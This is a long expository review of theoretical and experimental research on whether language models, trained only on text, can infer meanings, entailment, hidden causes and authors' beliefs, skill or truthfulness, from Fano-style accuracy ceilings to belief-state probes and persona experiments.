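Finally, the learner has no reason to think one value of m more likely than another, and nobody tells it the value. Real programmers write comments and manuals, and a writer with a particular number in mind usually mentions it somewhere. The languages in the proof contain only the two kinds of program, so no text in them can state m.

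In one respect, the set-up makes learning easier than it is in real life, because the oracle correctly answers any question the learner asks, whereas writers choose their own subjects and make mistakes. A later theorem about entailment addresses whether the frequencies of ordinary sentences could replace the oracle.

An appendix to the same work comes closer to the strong claim, in this case about beliefs. Merrill and colleagues imagine a corpus by many authors with different beliefs, and an oracle that answers "same" if at least one author would give two claims the same truth value. For example, the two claims might be that the earth is flat and that the moon landings were fake. In one population of two authors, both reject both claims. In another, the first author rejects both, but the second accepts the claim about the moon landings. The oracle answers "same" for both populations, because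 each includes an author who rejects both claims. Merrill and colleagues conclude that even infinitely many assertions would leave the populations' beliefs undetermined.

That seems too strong, because the learner could compare the claim about the moon landings with something everyone accepts, such as 2+2=4. The oracle would answer "same" only for the second population, where someone believes both. Real documents give a learner more information than the oracle does, since they usually keep one author's claims together.

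### How much one utterance leaves open

Cheng and Cotterell measure how much information is missing instead of asking whether perfect recovery is possible. They call the speaker's intended meaning M (Andreas's communicative intention), the utterance U and the context C. The context includes everything the speaker and listener share apart from the current utterance, such as the room they are in and the conversation so far.

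Their main quantity is the conditional entropy H(M | U), the average uncertainty about the meaning, in bits, that remains once a reader has seen the utterance. They split it into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The term H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains even for someone who knows the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume it is usually small, because people usually understand each other. The other term, I(M; C | U), is the information about the meaning that the context adds to the words.

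Suppose an office has eight employees, and each first name is shared by exactly two of them. Someone says "Ask Sam". If the speaker was equally likely to mean any of the eight, a listener starts with 3 bits of uncertainty, and the name reduces this to 1 bit, so H(M | U) = 1. If only one Sam is at work that day, the context removes the last bit, so H(M | U, C) = 0 and I(M; C | U) = 1. A reader who sees only the words has to guess between the two Sams and will be right half the time.

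Cheng and Cotterell's first theorem gives a ceiling on the probability p that such a reader is right:

p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(|M| − 1).

Here |M| is the number of possible meanings, and H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is correct. Since p appears on both sides, its upper bound is the largest value that satisfies the inequality. This bound is lower when the words leave more uncertainty about the meaning.

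The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory. After a reader guesses the meaning, someone who knows it can correct the guess in two steps. The first is to say whether the guess was right, which takes H₂(p) bits on average. If it was wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, the second is to identify the right meaning among the |M| − 1 others, which takes at most log₂(|M| − 1) bits. The guess and the correction together determine the meaning, so the correction must take at least H(M | U) bits on average. Rearranging gives the theorem. It also applies to a language model's activations, because the model computes them from the utterance, so they can't contain more information about the meaning than the utterance does.

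For the office, log₂ 7 is about 2.81, and the largest p that satisfies the inequality is about 0.86. The best reader achieves 0.5, which is consistent with the theorem but well below this ceiling. The ceiling is so high because it depends only on the number of missing bits and the number of possible meanings. One bit would also be missing if one employee were the right answer 86% of the time and the other seven shared the remaining 14% equally, and a reader could then be right 86% of the time.

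### Tests on artificial languages, subtitles and colours

Cheng and Cotterell compared their ceilings with the performance of trained networks. They began with six artificial languages, each with 10 meanings, 10 contexts and 15 utterances. Ten of the utterances were unambiguous, one for each meaning. The other five had a definite meaning in context and none without it. The languages differed in how often speakers used the unambiguous utterances, from never to always. Small networks learned to guess the meaning from the utterance alone, and their accuracy stayed below the ceiling in every language.

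A correct theorem doesn't need this kind of confirmation, but the design shows how loose the ceiling on accuracy is. In the language where speakers used unambiguous utterances 60% of the time, a perfect reader would get all of those right and one in ten of the rest, for an accuracy of 0.64, while the ceiling is about 0.81.

The second test used subtitles from Chinese television. Mandarin speakers often drop a pronoun when the listener can work it out, so "Have chewing gum?" can mean "Do you have chewing gum?" Cheng and Cotterell took 904,996 lines with exactly one pronoun each, spoken or dropped. The pronoun was dropped in 20.3% of them. The task was to identify each line's pronoun from a set of twelve. A baseline that copied the pronoun if it was spoken and otherwise guessed "I" was right 85% of the time.

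Cheng and Cotterell gave a sample of 50,000 lines to six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, three of which had also been trained on images. They then trained small networks to predict the pronoun from the models' activations. None did much better than the baseline, and all remained below the theorem's ceiling, which they report as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another.

That ceiling doesn't strictly apply to these models. Cheng and Cotterell treated each utterance as one of 13 forms (one of the twelve pronouns or no pronoun). A reader with only this information can't beat the baseline, so the gap between 0.85 and 0.93 again exists because the theorem's bound is loose. The models, however, read whole lines, and the other words may contain clues. For example, a question about chewing gum is more likely to be about "you" than about "I". A model that used such clues well enough could in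 principle exceed 0.93. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the poor results, which are a finding about six fairly small models.

For colours, Cheng and Cotterell used data from *Colors in Context* (Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017), in which 967 people played a game in pairs. Both players saw the same three patches of colour, and one described a target patch so that the other could click on it. Cheng and Cotterell kept 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly, and trained networks to predict the target's exact shade from a model's activations for a description such as "darkish red". A guess counted as correct if it fell within 0.2 of the target in a colour space whose three axes each run from 0 to 1. The estimated ceiling on accuracy was 0.70, and every model stayed below it.

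This ceiling comes from a second theorem, for continuous meanings, and its proof has a gap. The proof picks reference shades that are far apart and assigns every other shade to the nearest one. It then assumes that a guess close enough to the true shade is always assigned to the same reference shade. But two almost identical shades can lie on opposite sides of a boundary, so a good guess can still fall in the wrong group. A reader could therefore sometimes beat the ceiling, and 0.70 is better understood as an estimate. Guessing the shade is also harder than what the players had to do. The listener only had to tell three patches apart, and the speaker may never have meant to convey an exact shade.

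### What the rest of a document adds

The first theorem is sound, but it is about reading one utterance without its context. Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as context, and a language model usually has access to much of that. If an email mentions that one of the Sams is on holiday and two lines later says "Ask Sam", the missing bit is in the text. If D is the rest of the document, the relevant uncertainty is H(M | U, D), which can't be larger than H(M | U) and may be much smaller.

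Dropped pronouns show how large the difference can be. Yang, Tong and colleagues (2019) found that readers could infer 97% of them from the five sentences before and the two after (*Recovering Dropped Pronouns in Chinese Conversations via Modeling Their Referents*). In one example, the dropped word is "it" and refers to a computer mentioned several messages earlier. The figure comes from written and telephone conversations, in which people can't point at things, so it may be lower for television, where the audience can see what is happening.

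Models may fail to use information that is in the text, so it is risky to infer what a model knows from what its input contains. In *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?*, Li, Chen and He (2026) gave seven models Chinese passages to translate, with the surrounding text included, and had two bilingual judges check how the dropped pronouns were translated. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, translated 44% of them correctly. Stronger models have appeared since, and Li and colleagues note that even trained linguists find some of the underlying judgements hard.

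The theorem also doesn't limit what a corpus can teach about the world. Cheng and Cotterell write that a system can't learn what it can't represent, which is true of the meaning of a bare utterance. But that limit applies to every reader, however experienced. A native speaker of Mandarin who saw only the subtitle "Have chewing gum?" would lack the same information as the model. A model trained on years of the office's emails might learn that there are two Sams, what each does and which of them usually gets asked about invoices. It would still, correctly, be unsure which Sam a bare "Ask Sam" meant.

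### When a model continues its own text

A different problem arises when the model writes rather than reads, because authors act on knowledge that the model doesn't have. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a game in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of these games, which show the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew.

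The model learns that opening a box always leads to a prize. As a prediction about the expert this is right, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. Now the model plays the game itself and picks box 1 at random. Its chance of a prize is ½, but if it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty. Ortega and colleagues write the two probabilities as

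P(prize | box 1) = 1 and P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½,

where "do" marks a choice made without the expert's knowledge. The location of the prize is a confounder, a hidden cause of both the expert's choice and the outcome. When the model chooses, the location no longer influences the choice, so the choice is no longer evidence of the location.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe a language model that is asked who wrote a research paper. The model can't identify the author and happens to output "Maxwell", which becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next words. In the training documents, people who named a paper's author had usually seen the title page, so the name was good evidence of who wrote the paper. The model therefore uses its own guess as evidence and continues the answer as though Maxwell had written the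 paper.

The model makes this mistake because it has correctly inferred a link between what human authors write and what they know, but applies it to text that no informed author wrote. A model that hadn't learned this link would have no basis for relying on the name.

The model may not correct the mistake quickly, even with later experience. Ortega and colleagues simulated a player imitating an expert on five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The player knew how the expert behaved but not which machine was best. When it treated its own past choices as evidence of which machine was best, it settled on a wrong one in two of three runs of twenty rounds, even though it could see its winnings. When it learned only from the winnings, it moved towards the best machine in all three runs.

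Ortega and colleagues say that more documents of the same kind would not help, because the expert's knowledge would be missing from those too. They add that if a model's text ends up in a later training corpus, it will reinforce the mistake. The effect is small, however, when the earlier text already reveals what the author knew. For example, if the input includes the paper's title page, the model can read the name instead of guessing it.

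Feedback on the model's own choices does help. Douglas and colleagues trained a small model on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Only the experts knew the part of the code that changed from game to game. The model learned to predict that the padlock would open after its own guesses, as it had for the experts. They then trained it further on its own games, labelled with whether the padlock had really opened. The gap between its predictions and the true results fell from 1.39 to 0.18, where 0 is perfect. The model opened the padlock only slightly more often, 17.1% of the time compared with 16.3%, but it had largely stopped predicting success.

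## Proofs that text carries information about meaning and hidden causes

Suppose two stories both reach the sentence "Maria went back for the letter," but Maria hid the letter in a drawer in one story and behind a clock in the other. The next lines will probably differ, so a model that predicts both stories well has to process that sentence differently in each. If the stories differ only in the colour of Maria's coat, and the coat never matters again, the model can discard the colour and predict just as well.

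An optimal predictor must distinguish two histories if they imply different probabilities for what comes later, and has no reason to otherwise. So if an author's belief makes any difference to the text, a model that ignores it will predict less well than it could.

### Why the next token is not enough

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues used this principle to work out what a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, should represent. Their simplest example is a machine that repeatedly prints 0, then 1, then a random digit. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which of the three steps the machine is on, so each step has a probability of 1/3.

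Suppose the first digit is 1. The step that prints 0 can't produce a 1, the step that prints 1 always does, and the random step does half the time. The odds are therefore two to one that the digit came from the step that always prints 1 rather than the random step, so the machine is now at the random step with probability 2/3 and back at the step that prints 0 with probability 1/3.

Shai and colleagues call such a list of probabilities a belief state. The belief is that of an ideal reader about the machine, and has nothing to do with what an author believes. If η is the list before the reader sees a token x, the new list is

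η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾),

where each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the machine, starting from one step, prints x and moves to another. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

After the digits 10, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the same is true after 01. But after 01 the machine must be at its random step, so the next two digits are 00 half the time, while after 10 they are never 00. A predictor that treated the two histories as the same would predict the next digit just as well but the one after it less well, so training on the next token alone can reward a model for keeping information about the more distant future.

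A recurrent network carries a single internal state from one token to the next and can't look back, so if it predicts as well as possible, its state must provably hold everything relevant to the entire future. A transformer can look back at the whole text at every token, so it could leave some of this computation until the result is needed. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) says that earlier work by Shai and colleagues showed that transformers, too, must represent the probabilities of the entire future. Shai and colleagues were more cautious and treated this as a hypothesis to test.

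### Belief states inside trained networks

Their first test used a hidden process with three states that prints the letters A, B and C. A belief state about it consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so one can plot it as a point in a triangle. The belief states a reader can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer only on the letters. They then looked for a plane in its 64-dimensional activations on which each text's position matched its belief state. The points on the best plane closely reproduced the fractal.

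The fractal became clearer during training. It also appeared when they fitted the plane to 20% of the texts and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the texts, the pattern collapsed to a point in the middle of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce fractals from just any data.

Each belief state in this process implies different probabilities for the next letter, so the network might have been representing only those probabilities. Shai and colleagues therefore trained another transformer on a process that generates two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. A reader can be in 36 different belief states, many of which imply the same probabilities for the next bit. The distances between the network's representations of these states matched the distances between the belief states well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect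 match) and the distances between next-bit probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The belief states were spread over several layers, and the last layer had lost some of the distinctions between them, as expected if it only has to produce the next bit.

So a network can learn to track a hidden cause that its training data never show, but this doesn't mean it has found the actual cause. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden processes would produce exactly the same sequences. They expect a network to represent the smallest one, because the data could contain no evidence for a larger one even if a larger one had produced them.

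*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of authors, because its training data record two simulated agents reacting to each other. Each agent has a hidden memory and receives the other's output as input. A transformer trained on the joint record held a separate belief state for each agent, and linear probes recovered both almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief that a different history would have produced. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to the correct predictions for the new belief, although the method didn't work well for some other pairs of agents.

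Separate representations also take much less space. Ten independent processes with three states each have 59,049 joint states, so an ideal reader would need 59,048 numbers to track them as one system but only 20 to track each process separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives the mathematics for this case and predicts that networks will represent different processes in directions at right angles to each other. Real text has far more hidden causes than a model has activations, so some saving of this kind is probably necessary for the idea to apply to language.

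But Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any pair of interleaved sequences could have come from two agents in a feedback loop. So if a network represents its data as the work of two agents, that shows the description is useful for prediction, but it doesn't show that two agents produced the data.

The networks in all these experiments were small and trained on the process in question. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead gave six existing language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes. They had designed 30 of these processes for the study, so the models had almost certainly never seen those 30. After 15,000 letters, linear probes could recover the belief states from the activations with R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. For two of the four families of processes,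 the probes recovered the belief states more accurately than the true probabilities of the next letter would have allowed. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief state in the activations with another, the models' predictions shifted to match the new one.

These results have limits. Probes can also recover a surprising amount from sequences with only short-range patterns, and most of the models' predictions were about as accurate as those of a simple predictor that looks at the last few letters. Balcells and colleagues can't rule out that their interventions worked through the part of the belief state that determines the next letter. Still, the models had to infer both the process and its current state from the prompt, roughly as a reader does with an unfamiliar author.

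Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so researchers have no correct answers to train a probe on. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for triangles and similar shapes among the features of Gemma 2 9B without such answers. It found 13 candidates, but only a few carried predictive information that single features did not. The paper presents these results as preliminary evidence.

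### Entailment in the frequencies of sentences

Hidden states of this kind are very different from the meanings of sentences. One relation between meanings is entailment, where a sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true whenever x is. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a theorem that William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen proved in 2022. The theorem shows how to determine entailment from sentence frequencies alone, without the oracle that answered questions about equal values in Merrill's earlier proofs.

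The simplest version assumes that every author is a uniformly truthful speaker. Such a speaker picks each sentence at random from those that are true according to the speaker's beliefs, with equal probability for each. One of the options is always an end mark, which finishes the text. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. Then x entails y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx).

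In this example, a corpus describes a person called Jo. A third of the authors believe Jo has no cat, a third believe Jo has one, and a third believe Jo has two. The language has two sentences, "has a cat" and "has two cats", and an end mark. Authors who believe Jo has two cats can write either sentence or stop, and they do each a third of the time. Those who believe Jo has one cat choose between "has a cat" and stopping, and those who believe Jo has none can only stop. The table shows how much each group contributes to the probability of four openings.

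| Author believes | "two", then "a" | "two", then "two" | "a", then "two" | "a", then "a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 |
| Two cats | 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27 | 1/27 | 1/27 | 1/27 |
| Total | 1/27 | 1/27 | 4/108 | 13/108 |

The first two totals are equal, so "has two cats" entails "has a cat", but the last two differ, so the reverse entailment doesn't hold.

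The same proof works for any sentences x and y. An author who has just written x believes x and could write it again. If y is true in every belief state in which x is true, each of these authors is as likely to write y next as to repeat x, so p(xy) equals p(xx). If some authors believe x but not y, they add to p(xx) but not to p(xy), so p(xy) is smaller.

One could also work out from this corpus how common each belief is. One text in nine begins with "has two cats", and authors who believe Jo has two cats begin this way a third of the time, so they must be a third of all authors. But one couldn't work out how many cats Jo has, because authors who share a belief about Jo write the same way whether or not it is true.

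### Authors who want to be informative

Real authors don't choose true sentences at random. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people try to be informative without saying more than they need to. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore also considered Gricean speakers, who write y after x with a probability proportional to

exp(information that y adds after x − cost of y),

where longer sentences usually cost more. Information counts as negative if the sentence is false by the speaker's beliefs. The test for entailment is now whether the following score is zero, with $ standing for the end mark:

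E(x, y) = log [p(xy) / p(x$)] − log [p(yy) / p(y$)].

An author who has just written y adds no information by repeating it, so the second ratio, which compares repeating y with stopping, depends only on how much effort it takes to write y. If x entails y, writing y after x adds no information either, so the first ratio equals the second and the score is zero. The original theorem also included the converse, that a score of zero always means entailment. An erratum corrected this, because the score can also be zero when y nearly contradicts x.

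Applying the test by counting sentences would require an enormous corpus. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimated that four-word sentences would require about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 was trained on. Ten-word sentences would require about 10¹⁷, because each additional word multiplies the number needed by 21.

A language model can do better than counting because it uses similar sentences to estimate the probability of ones it has never seen. In a simulation with artificial Gricean speakers, even a very simple model that predicted each sentence from the two before it separated entailed pairs from others better than counts from the same corpus did. But the test also uses p(yy), the probability that somebody writes the same sentence twice in a row. People rarely do this, so a model can estimate p(yy) badly and still have a low training loss.

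Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also proved a more general result that doesn't depend on Grice. It covers any way in which meaning might influence what people write, and any relation between meanings, such as entailment or contradiction. The relation can be recovered from the probabilities of texts if and only if any two languages that differ in this relation give at least one text a different probability. This is the disputed premise of the sceptical argument in mathematical form. They think it uncontroversial that meaning influences what people write. Their result doesn't supply a method for recovering the relation, and there may not be a practical one.

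### The test on real models

Merrill and colleagues applied the Gricean test to models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, most of which had been trained only to predict text. For sentence pairs that people had labelled as entailed or not, they computed the score E from each model's probabilities and checked how well it separated the two groups.

It separated them with accuracy well above chance but far from perfect, and models that predicted text better generally did better on the test. During the training of one model, Pythia 12B, the score's accuracy rose sharply after about a billion tokens on three of the four main collections. The models' probabilities therefore vary with a relation between meanings that nobody labelled in the training text.

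Contrary to the theory, entailed sentences had higher scores than non-entailed ones in the main collections. According to the theory, they should have lower scores, because people avoid telling readers what they already know. The predicted direction worked better only for some special constructions, such as sentences that differ in "and" and "or". Merrill and colleagues also trained a small classifier on only the four log probabilities in the formula, and it mostly learned weights with the opposite signs to those in the theorem.

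To find out why, the researchers took runs of six consecutive sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and online answers, and looked for runs where the first five sentences entailed the sixth. They used two automatic classifiers to pick out candidates, then removed the mistakes by hand. That left between 0.24% of runs (on Wikipedia) and 1.88% (in one collection of news). On cautious assumptions, a Gricean speaker would write such a sentence at most about once in 22,000 times, so people do it roughly 50 to 400 times as often as the theory allows.

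About 44% of the examples were repetitions, often for emphasis. A reviewer whose beer came with a lemon in it added "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. For example, one reviewer described some watery oysters at length and then wrote that they were disappointing. The reader could have worked this out, but reviews often end with a verdict.

Merrill and colleagues tried two ways to repair the theory. In the first, they assumed that authors repeat themselves in case the reader misses something. If that fully explained the reversal, a modified test that repeats the first sentence several times should have restored the original direction. But the reversed test still worked, and even improved. In the second, they assumed that an explanation makes its conclusion easier to process, so authors are more willing to state the conclusion afterwards. This could account for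 the reversal, but it doesn't yet predict which constructions will be exceptions. Merrill and colleagues also note that systematic errors in the models' probabilities could cause the reversal, regardless of what people write.

Anyone who had trusted the theorem would have done worse than chance on the main collections. Merrill and colleagues knew the direction was wrong only because they had labels. How much one can infer from text therefore depends on having a correct theory of why people write, and a plausible theory that is slightly wrong can reverse the conclusion. This also applies to inferring beliefs, since the calculation about Jo's cats would give a wrong answer if authors enjoyed mentioning second cats more than the theory assumed. A language model has the advantage of learning from the corpus how often people repeat themselves, so it doesn't have to start from Grice's principles.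 But a researcher who wants to infer meanings from its probabilities still needs to know how the two are related.

### Representing a cause and being sure of it

A further theorem concerns a model's activations instead of its output. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts c, such as a topic or an author's mood, produce both the text so far, x, and the next token, y:

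p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) · p(y | c) · p(c), summed over all combinations of concepts c.

A reader who knew how this process works could calculate p(c | x), the probability of each combination of concepts given the text so far. Statisticians call this the posterior. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the activations f(x) from which a model computes its next-token probabilities are approximately

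f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c | x)] + b,

where [log p(c | x)] is the list of log posteriors for all combinations, A is a fixed table of numbers and b a fixed vector. If this holds, next-token prediction leads a model to represent what the text implies about its hidden causes, and to do so in a linear form. This would help explain why linear probes work so often.

The conditions are demanding:

- The model must have learned the true next-token probabilities, which takes enough data, a flexible enough network and successful training.
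- Its vocabulary must contain enough tokens whose output vectors point in different directions. This is nearly always true.
- The text so far and the next token must together leave almost no doubt about the concepts.
- For the tokens used in the proof, swapping one for another must change the probabilities of the concepts only slightly.

The formula for p(x, y) also depends on a strong assumption, that the earlier text gives no further help in predicting the next token once the concepts are known. A topic and a mood aren't enough to satisfy this, because the next word also depends on grammar and on what the author has just said, so c would have to include those too.

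The theorem also doesn't guarantee that one can recover the whole posterior from the activations. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, and a model with a few thousand activations can't store a separate number for each, so different posteriors may produce the same activations. Because Liu and colleagues can choose what counts as a concept, their result doesn't show that a model separates an author's beliefs from the truth.

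Even a model that represented the posterior perfectly could remain uncertain. In the office with two Sams, the right posterior for "Ask Sam" with no other context is one half for each, and learning more from text would not improve on it. Liu's theorem is therefore compatible with Cheng and Cotterell's ceiling on how often a reader can be right. However, the theorem guarantees its approximation only when little doubt remains, so the guarantee is weakest for ambiguous sentences like this one.

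Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, measured both kinds of shortfall in one experiment. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea added one of eight fixed vectors to its activations at every token, which slightly changed its choice of words. The vectors were arranged in a ring, and at each token the active vector stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the documents alone and probed it for the active vector.

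An ideal reader, who knew the switching rule and exactly how each vector changed the writer's probabilities, would have identified the active vector 76.2% of the time. A probe on the small transformer was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and its estimates followed the ideal reader's changing probabilities moderately well (R² = 0.49). Most of the probe's accuracy came from information about how each vector affects the wording, since a transformer trained on documents in which the vectors switched in no particular order scored 52%. The ideal reader would still be wrong about 24% of the time because the text doesn't contain enough evidence to identify the vector. The probe's accuracy was about 18 percentage points lower than the ideal reader's because the transformer failed to learn some of the available information or the probe failed to find it.

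## Experiments in which a model must infer who wrote the text

Jerpelea's transformer learned something about a hidden vector that had influenced its training documents, but a vector is not much like an author. Other researchers have trained models on text by authors who differ in their beliefs, chess skill or accuracy, and checked whether the models responded to those differences.

Such experiments can test Andreas's claims that models sometimes infer partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect what the models write.

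### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

To illustrate both claims, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions and B-type authors believe a different set. O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the propositions contradict each other. One author writes each article, which is a list of propositions that the author believes.

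He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network on them. No article stated its author's type, but knowing the type helps predict the next proposition. Suppose the two sets are equally large and have no propositions in common. The first proposition is equally likely to come from either set, and a network that did not use the author's type would give the same odds for every later proposition. If the first comes from the A set, the author is A-type with probability 2/3 and O-type with probability 1/3, so the next proposition comes from the A set with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. After five propositions from the A set, this probability rises to 65/66.

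A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the author's type in new articles with 98% accuracy. If each proposition is one token and the two sets are as I have just supposed, even an ideal reader would be right only 97.9% of the time, because one O-type article in 16 begins by chance with five propositions from the same set.

To test the second claim, Andreas set the network's initial internal state to its average value for A-type articles. The network then produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise, although nobody had trained it to take instructions about authors.

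When the network wrote freely, 31% of its articles fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author and 36% fitted only an O-type author. Most articles were therefore internally consistent, but they could contradict one another. If the A set includes "cats are mammals" and the B set includes the opposite, the network will write the first in some articles and the second in others. It picks the first proposition of an article at random. That proposition makes one type of author more likely, and the network's later predictions follow from that. The network therefore has no single belief about cats, although it does predict what an A-type author would write about them.

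The same thing happens when people use language models to simulate survey respondents. As Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, a short description such as "a nurse from Ohio" fits many people, so a model may give the nurse different politics in two runs. They don't regard this as an error, because in each run the model continues the text as a different person who fits the description.

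Post-training changes this behaviour. Kang and colleagues used five collections of conversations to compare seven models before and after instruction tuning. Before tuning, the models predicted people's replies about as well as their own. Afterwards, they predicted their own replies very well and people's much less well. A chatbot's behaviour is therefore poor evidence about the mixture of authors that next-token prediction produces.

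Andreas's authors are much simpler than real ones. They write exactly what they believe, so a probe for what they intend to say would also detect what they believe. The encyclopedia also contains no sign of which set is true, so the network could identify an author's beliefs almost perfectly and still have no evidence about cats.

### Reviewers' opinions and chess players' skill

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), from OpenAI, is an early example with real text. The researchers trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without showing it the star ratings. One of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. This unit alone classified film reviews from another website with 92.3% accuracy, and using all the units raised that only to 92.9%. When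 the researchers fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network mostly generated reviews with that sentiment, though some of the negative ones still included praise.

Reviewers state their opinions openly, so this trait was fairly easy to find. A review by someone paid to praise a hammock they had never seen would probably produce the same value in the unit as a review by a delighted customer. The unit tracks the opinion a review conveys, which is part of the communicative intention, but the experiment doesn't show that it tracks what the reviewer really thinks.

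One chess move reveals little about a player's skill, so a model must infer it from many moves. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a transformer with 50 million parameters on the written moves of 16 million games between people, without their ratings. He then trained a probe to predict White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. The untrained network's error was this low because most of the players had similar ratings. Karvonen therefore tested an easier distinction, whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was correct 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the untrained network.

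He also averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and subtracted the weak players' average from the strong players'. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations should make it predict the moves of stronger players. In ordinary games against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish, adding the vector raised the model's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the win rate to 11.9%.

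The effect was much larger when each game began with 20 random moves. The vector raised the model's win rate in these games from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves, the model predicts the rest of the game as if the players were bad at chess. That would be a good prediction about people, and it would mean that the model normally plays worse than it can. The result is hard to explain if the model has learned only which moves are common overall. But the vector contains everything that differs on average between the two groups of games, including the kinds of position that strong players reach, so adding it may have changed more than the model's estimate of skill.

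### Authors who are usually right

A model that can tell authors who are usually right from those who are usually wrong might learn something about the world as well as about the authors. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose this in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They note that no author is right about everything, but truthful authors may have enough in common, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, for a model to group them into one "persona". The model could then predict that an author who is right about vaccines will also be right about the moon landings.

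The researchers tested the idea on arithmetic with invented operators. Each operator had two interpretations, one of which they randomly chose to be true. For example, if the true interpretation is addition and the false one is subtraction, the true result for 3 and 2 is 5 and the false result is 1. Every equation began with a symbol for the agent who wrote it. Truthful agents used the true interpretation of each operator at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents used it at most 20% of the time.

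The researchers trained small transformers on these equations but left out some agents' equations for one operator, then tested what the models predicted when those agents used it. The models favoured the true answer for agents who had been truthful about the other three operators, and the false answer for agents who had been untruthful about them. In a second version, the fully observed agents were each truthful about a different pair of operators, so no group was truthful in general. The models' predictions then varied widely but tended to be false even for the most truthful of the partly observed agents, because the most similar agent in the training data was wrong about the missing operator.

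Probes could recover both answers from the activations, whichever agent had written the equation. For the most truthful agent, they recovered the true answer 100% of the time and the false one 79% of the time, compared with 46% and 24% for unrelated operations. This is consistent with a model that computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the author.

The model learned that the agents fell into two groups and which agents belonged to each, but it couldn't have learned from the equations which group was truthful. Joshi and colleagues assigned the true interpretations at random, so they could have swapped the labels "true" and "false" after training without changing any equations. They also acknowledge that the symbol at the start of each equation identified the agent, so the model didn't have to infer the author from the text.

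Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) removed these symbols in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. Each training example made two claims, in effect "the capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". In 99% of examples both answers were correct, and in the rest both were random. A wrong first answer therefore meant that the second was random too, and the network could use this to predict the second answer better. Doing so lowered the prediction loss by only about 0.08 bits per example on average, whereas the reduction would have been a whole bit if half the examples were corrupted. The network still learned to do it. It memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 training steps, but its activations began to separate correct examples from corrupted ones only after about 7,500.

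A larger model trained on ordinary text behaves similarly. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a factual sentence to complete, and the model assigned the correct word a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

But the correct answer in their artificial data is just the most frequent one, so the network would treat a popular misconception as true. Their evidence that false statements cluster in real documents is also weak. In about 2,900 news articles, two mentions of events in the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But labels of this type record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an article that correctly reports two cancelled meetings would count as containing two false mentions.

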